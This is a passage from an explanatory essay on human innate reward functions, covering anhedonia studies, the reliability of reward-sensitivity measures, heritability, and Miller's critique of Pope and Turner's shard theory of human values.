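The most direct recent test also found no link between anhedonia and reward sensitivity. In *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) screened 1,000 people online and compared 111 who had high anhedonia scores with 95 who had very low ones. Average reward sensitivity was 5.89 in the high-anhedonia group and 5.53 in the other. The data were about five times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did.

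Anhedonia may still involve a loss of reward that these tasks fail to detect. The tasks mostly use small sums of money or points, while many people with anhedonia complain that they no longer enjoy their friends or hobbies.

### How stable the measurements are

A lasting difference between two people should still be there two weeks later. Researchers check this by testing the same people twice and calculating the test-retest reliability, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

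Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, did this with a game in which people chose repeatedly among four options whose chances of winning and losing kept changing. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* (2023) used many short runs of a game, and *EMOTICOM* (2016) used a battery of psychological tests. Questionnaires ask people directly how much they pursue and enjoy rewards. *Beyond risk reduction* (2025) gives figures for one of these questionnaires, but they show only how consistently people answer its different questions, not whether people give the same answers later.

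| Measure | Reliability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on reward, agreement between questions | 0.61 to 0.82 | *Beyond risk reduction* |
| Reward sensitivity, four-option game | 0.52, or 0.68 when one model covers both sessions | Mkrtchian and colleagues |
| Reward sensitivity, repeated short games | 0.34 | *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning* |
| Speeding up to win money | 0.37 | *EMOTICOM* |
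| Learning rate for wins | 0.15 | *EMOTICOM* |

Brain measures can be worse, as the study of adolescents' brain signals during a learning task found.

Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker. If a task has a reliability of 0.34 and a questionnaire 0.75, a true correlation of 0.5 between them will be measured as about 0.25. Low reliability also limits the heritability that twin studies can find. Even if reward sensitivity were entirely genetic, identical twins' scores could correlate no more strongly than one person's scores on two occasions, so a task with a reliability of 0.34 would give a heritability of at most 34%.

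Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave 548 people five tasks. Most estimates were fairly stable over two weeks, but those that should have measured the same thing in different tasks barely agreed, and noise explained only part of this. The highest correlation, between the inverse temperatures of two tasks, was 0.23, or 0.35 after allowing for noise. Correlations with symptoms were around 0.1, so the estimates accounted for about 1% of the variation in symptoms. In a modified version of the task that Huys and colleagues had used, three of the four estimates had a reliability of zero.

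Practice can also raise estimates of a person's reward sensitivity. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025) reports that the estimates nearly tripled between the first session and another three days later. Participants had probably learned to play the game more consistently, since money is unlikely to have become three times as rewarding in three days. These estimates are therefore a poor measure of an innate reward function.

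### Miller and shard theory

Miller used heritability to criticize shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's 2022 account of how people come to have values. In this theory, genes supply crude reward circuitry, and a person's values are learned habits of thought and action that grow up around it. Miller called this close to a "blank slate" view. In *The heritability of human values*, Miller argued that if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth, genes' influence should fade as people gain experience. But heritability often rises with age. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behavior rose between the ages of two and seven.

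Pope and Turner replied that their theory concerns how genes influence values and doesn't predict any particular heritability, though they would have guessed about 50%. Their main claim is that genes have to work around the difficulty of connecting reward circuits to learned concepts.

Byrnes suggests why heritability might rise with age even if people learn most of their values. Suppose Alice's innate rewards make her receptive to authoritarian ideas, but she grows up without hearing any. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is much more likely to come across such ideas and adopt them. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what kind of innate reward could have this effect.

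Suppose that the company at a party is worth 0.8 to one child and 0.6 to another, and that the noise is worth −0.7 to both. The first child gets a net reward of 0.1 and learns to go to parties, while the second gets −0.1 and learns to stay at home. Parents decide where young children spend their time, so at first the two may live in much the same way. By the age of thirty, the first may have many friends, while the second has a large collection of books. The small difference in an innate weight has produced a large difference in learned values, and an identical twin of either child would probably have developed similarly.

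Miller's evidence therefore counts against the claim that everyone starts with the same rewards and learns in the same way. It doesn't show that genes specify political or religious values. It also doesn't show that upbringing has no effect, because most twins in a study grow up in the same culture, and the method can't detect the effects of what they all share. In *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, the behavior geneticist Eric Turkheimer similarly says that heritability figures don't show how much the environment could change a difference between people. When a commenter on *The heritability of human values* objected that the statistic couldn't support the argument, Miller asked what measure would be better, and the commenter had none to offer.

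Miller also suspects that experience can't easily change the circuits that compute reward, because otherwise other people would exploit them. If flattery or advertising could change what someone finds rewarding, that person would soon be serving the flatterer's or advertiser's interests instead of their own. This is a good reason to expect limits on acquired rewards, but it doesn't rule them out. Parents usually share their children's interests, so children might have evolved to acquire rewards from them. People can also exploit learned values, yet evolution has not made those fixed.

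Genetic differences might instead affect only how people learn. One commenter compared people to artificial learning systems with different settings, such as how strongly they favor curiosity and how their learning rates change with age. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers may be an example. But some of these settings are part of the reward function. If new information is more rewarding to one child than to another, the children differ in their innate rewards as well as in how they learn. The same is true if they differ in how much pain hurts or how pleasant they find company.

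### One reward function or many

The simplest explanation of these findings is that people share a list of innate rewards but weight them differently. The formula with separate weights for food, company and sex can describe either a family of such reward functions or a single human reward function that takes a person's genes as an input. Which description we choose doesn't affect what anyone will find rewarding. Genes don't record what a person has learned, so including them as an input doesn't add acquired rewards.

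People would share the same innate rewards, but almost everyone would have a unique set of weights. If there are 100 innate rewards, as Rolls suggests, and each weight can take only three values, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. Even identical twins might not match exactly, since the average pair differs by about 360 new mutations.

If learning can create new rewards, people could differ in what rewards them, which is a more basic difference than one in sensitivity. Each person might find something rewarding that nobody else does, such as one particular football team. The best people to study for such differences are identical twins with different experiences, like the imagined pair who disagree about chili.

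People can differ in how much weight they give a reward without differing in their innate reward functions. If Pulcu and colleagues are right that depressed people's sensitivity to reward returns to normal when they recover, two people with the same innate function could get different rewards from the same dinner because one of them is depressed.
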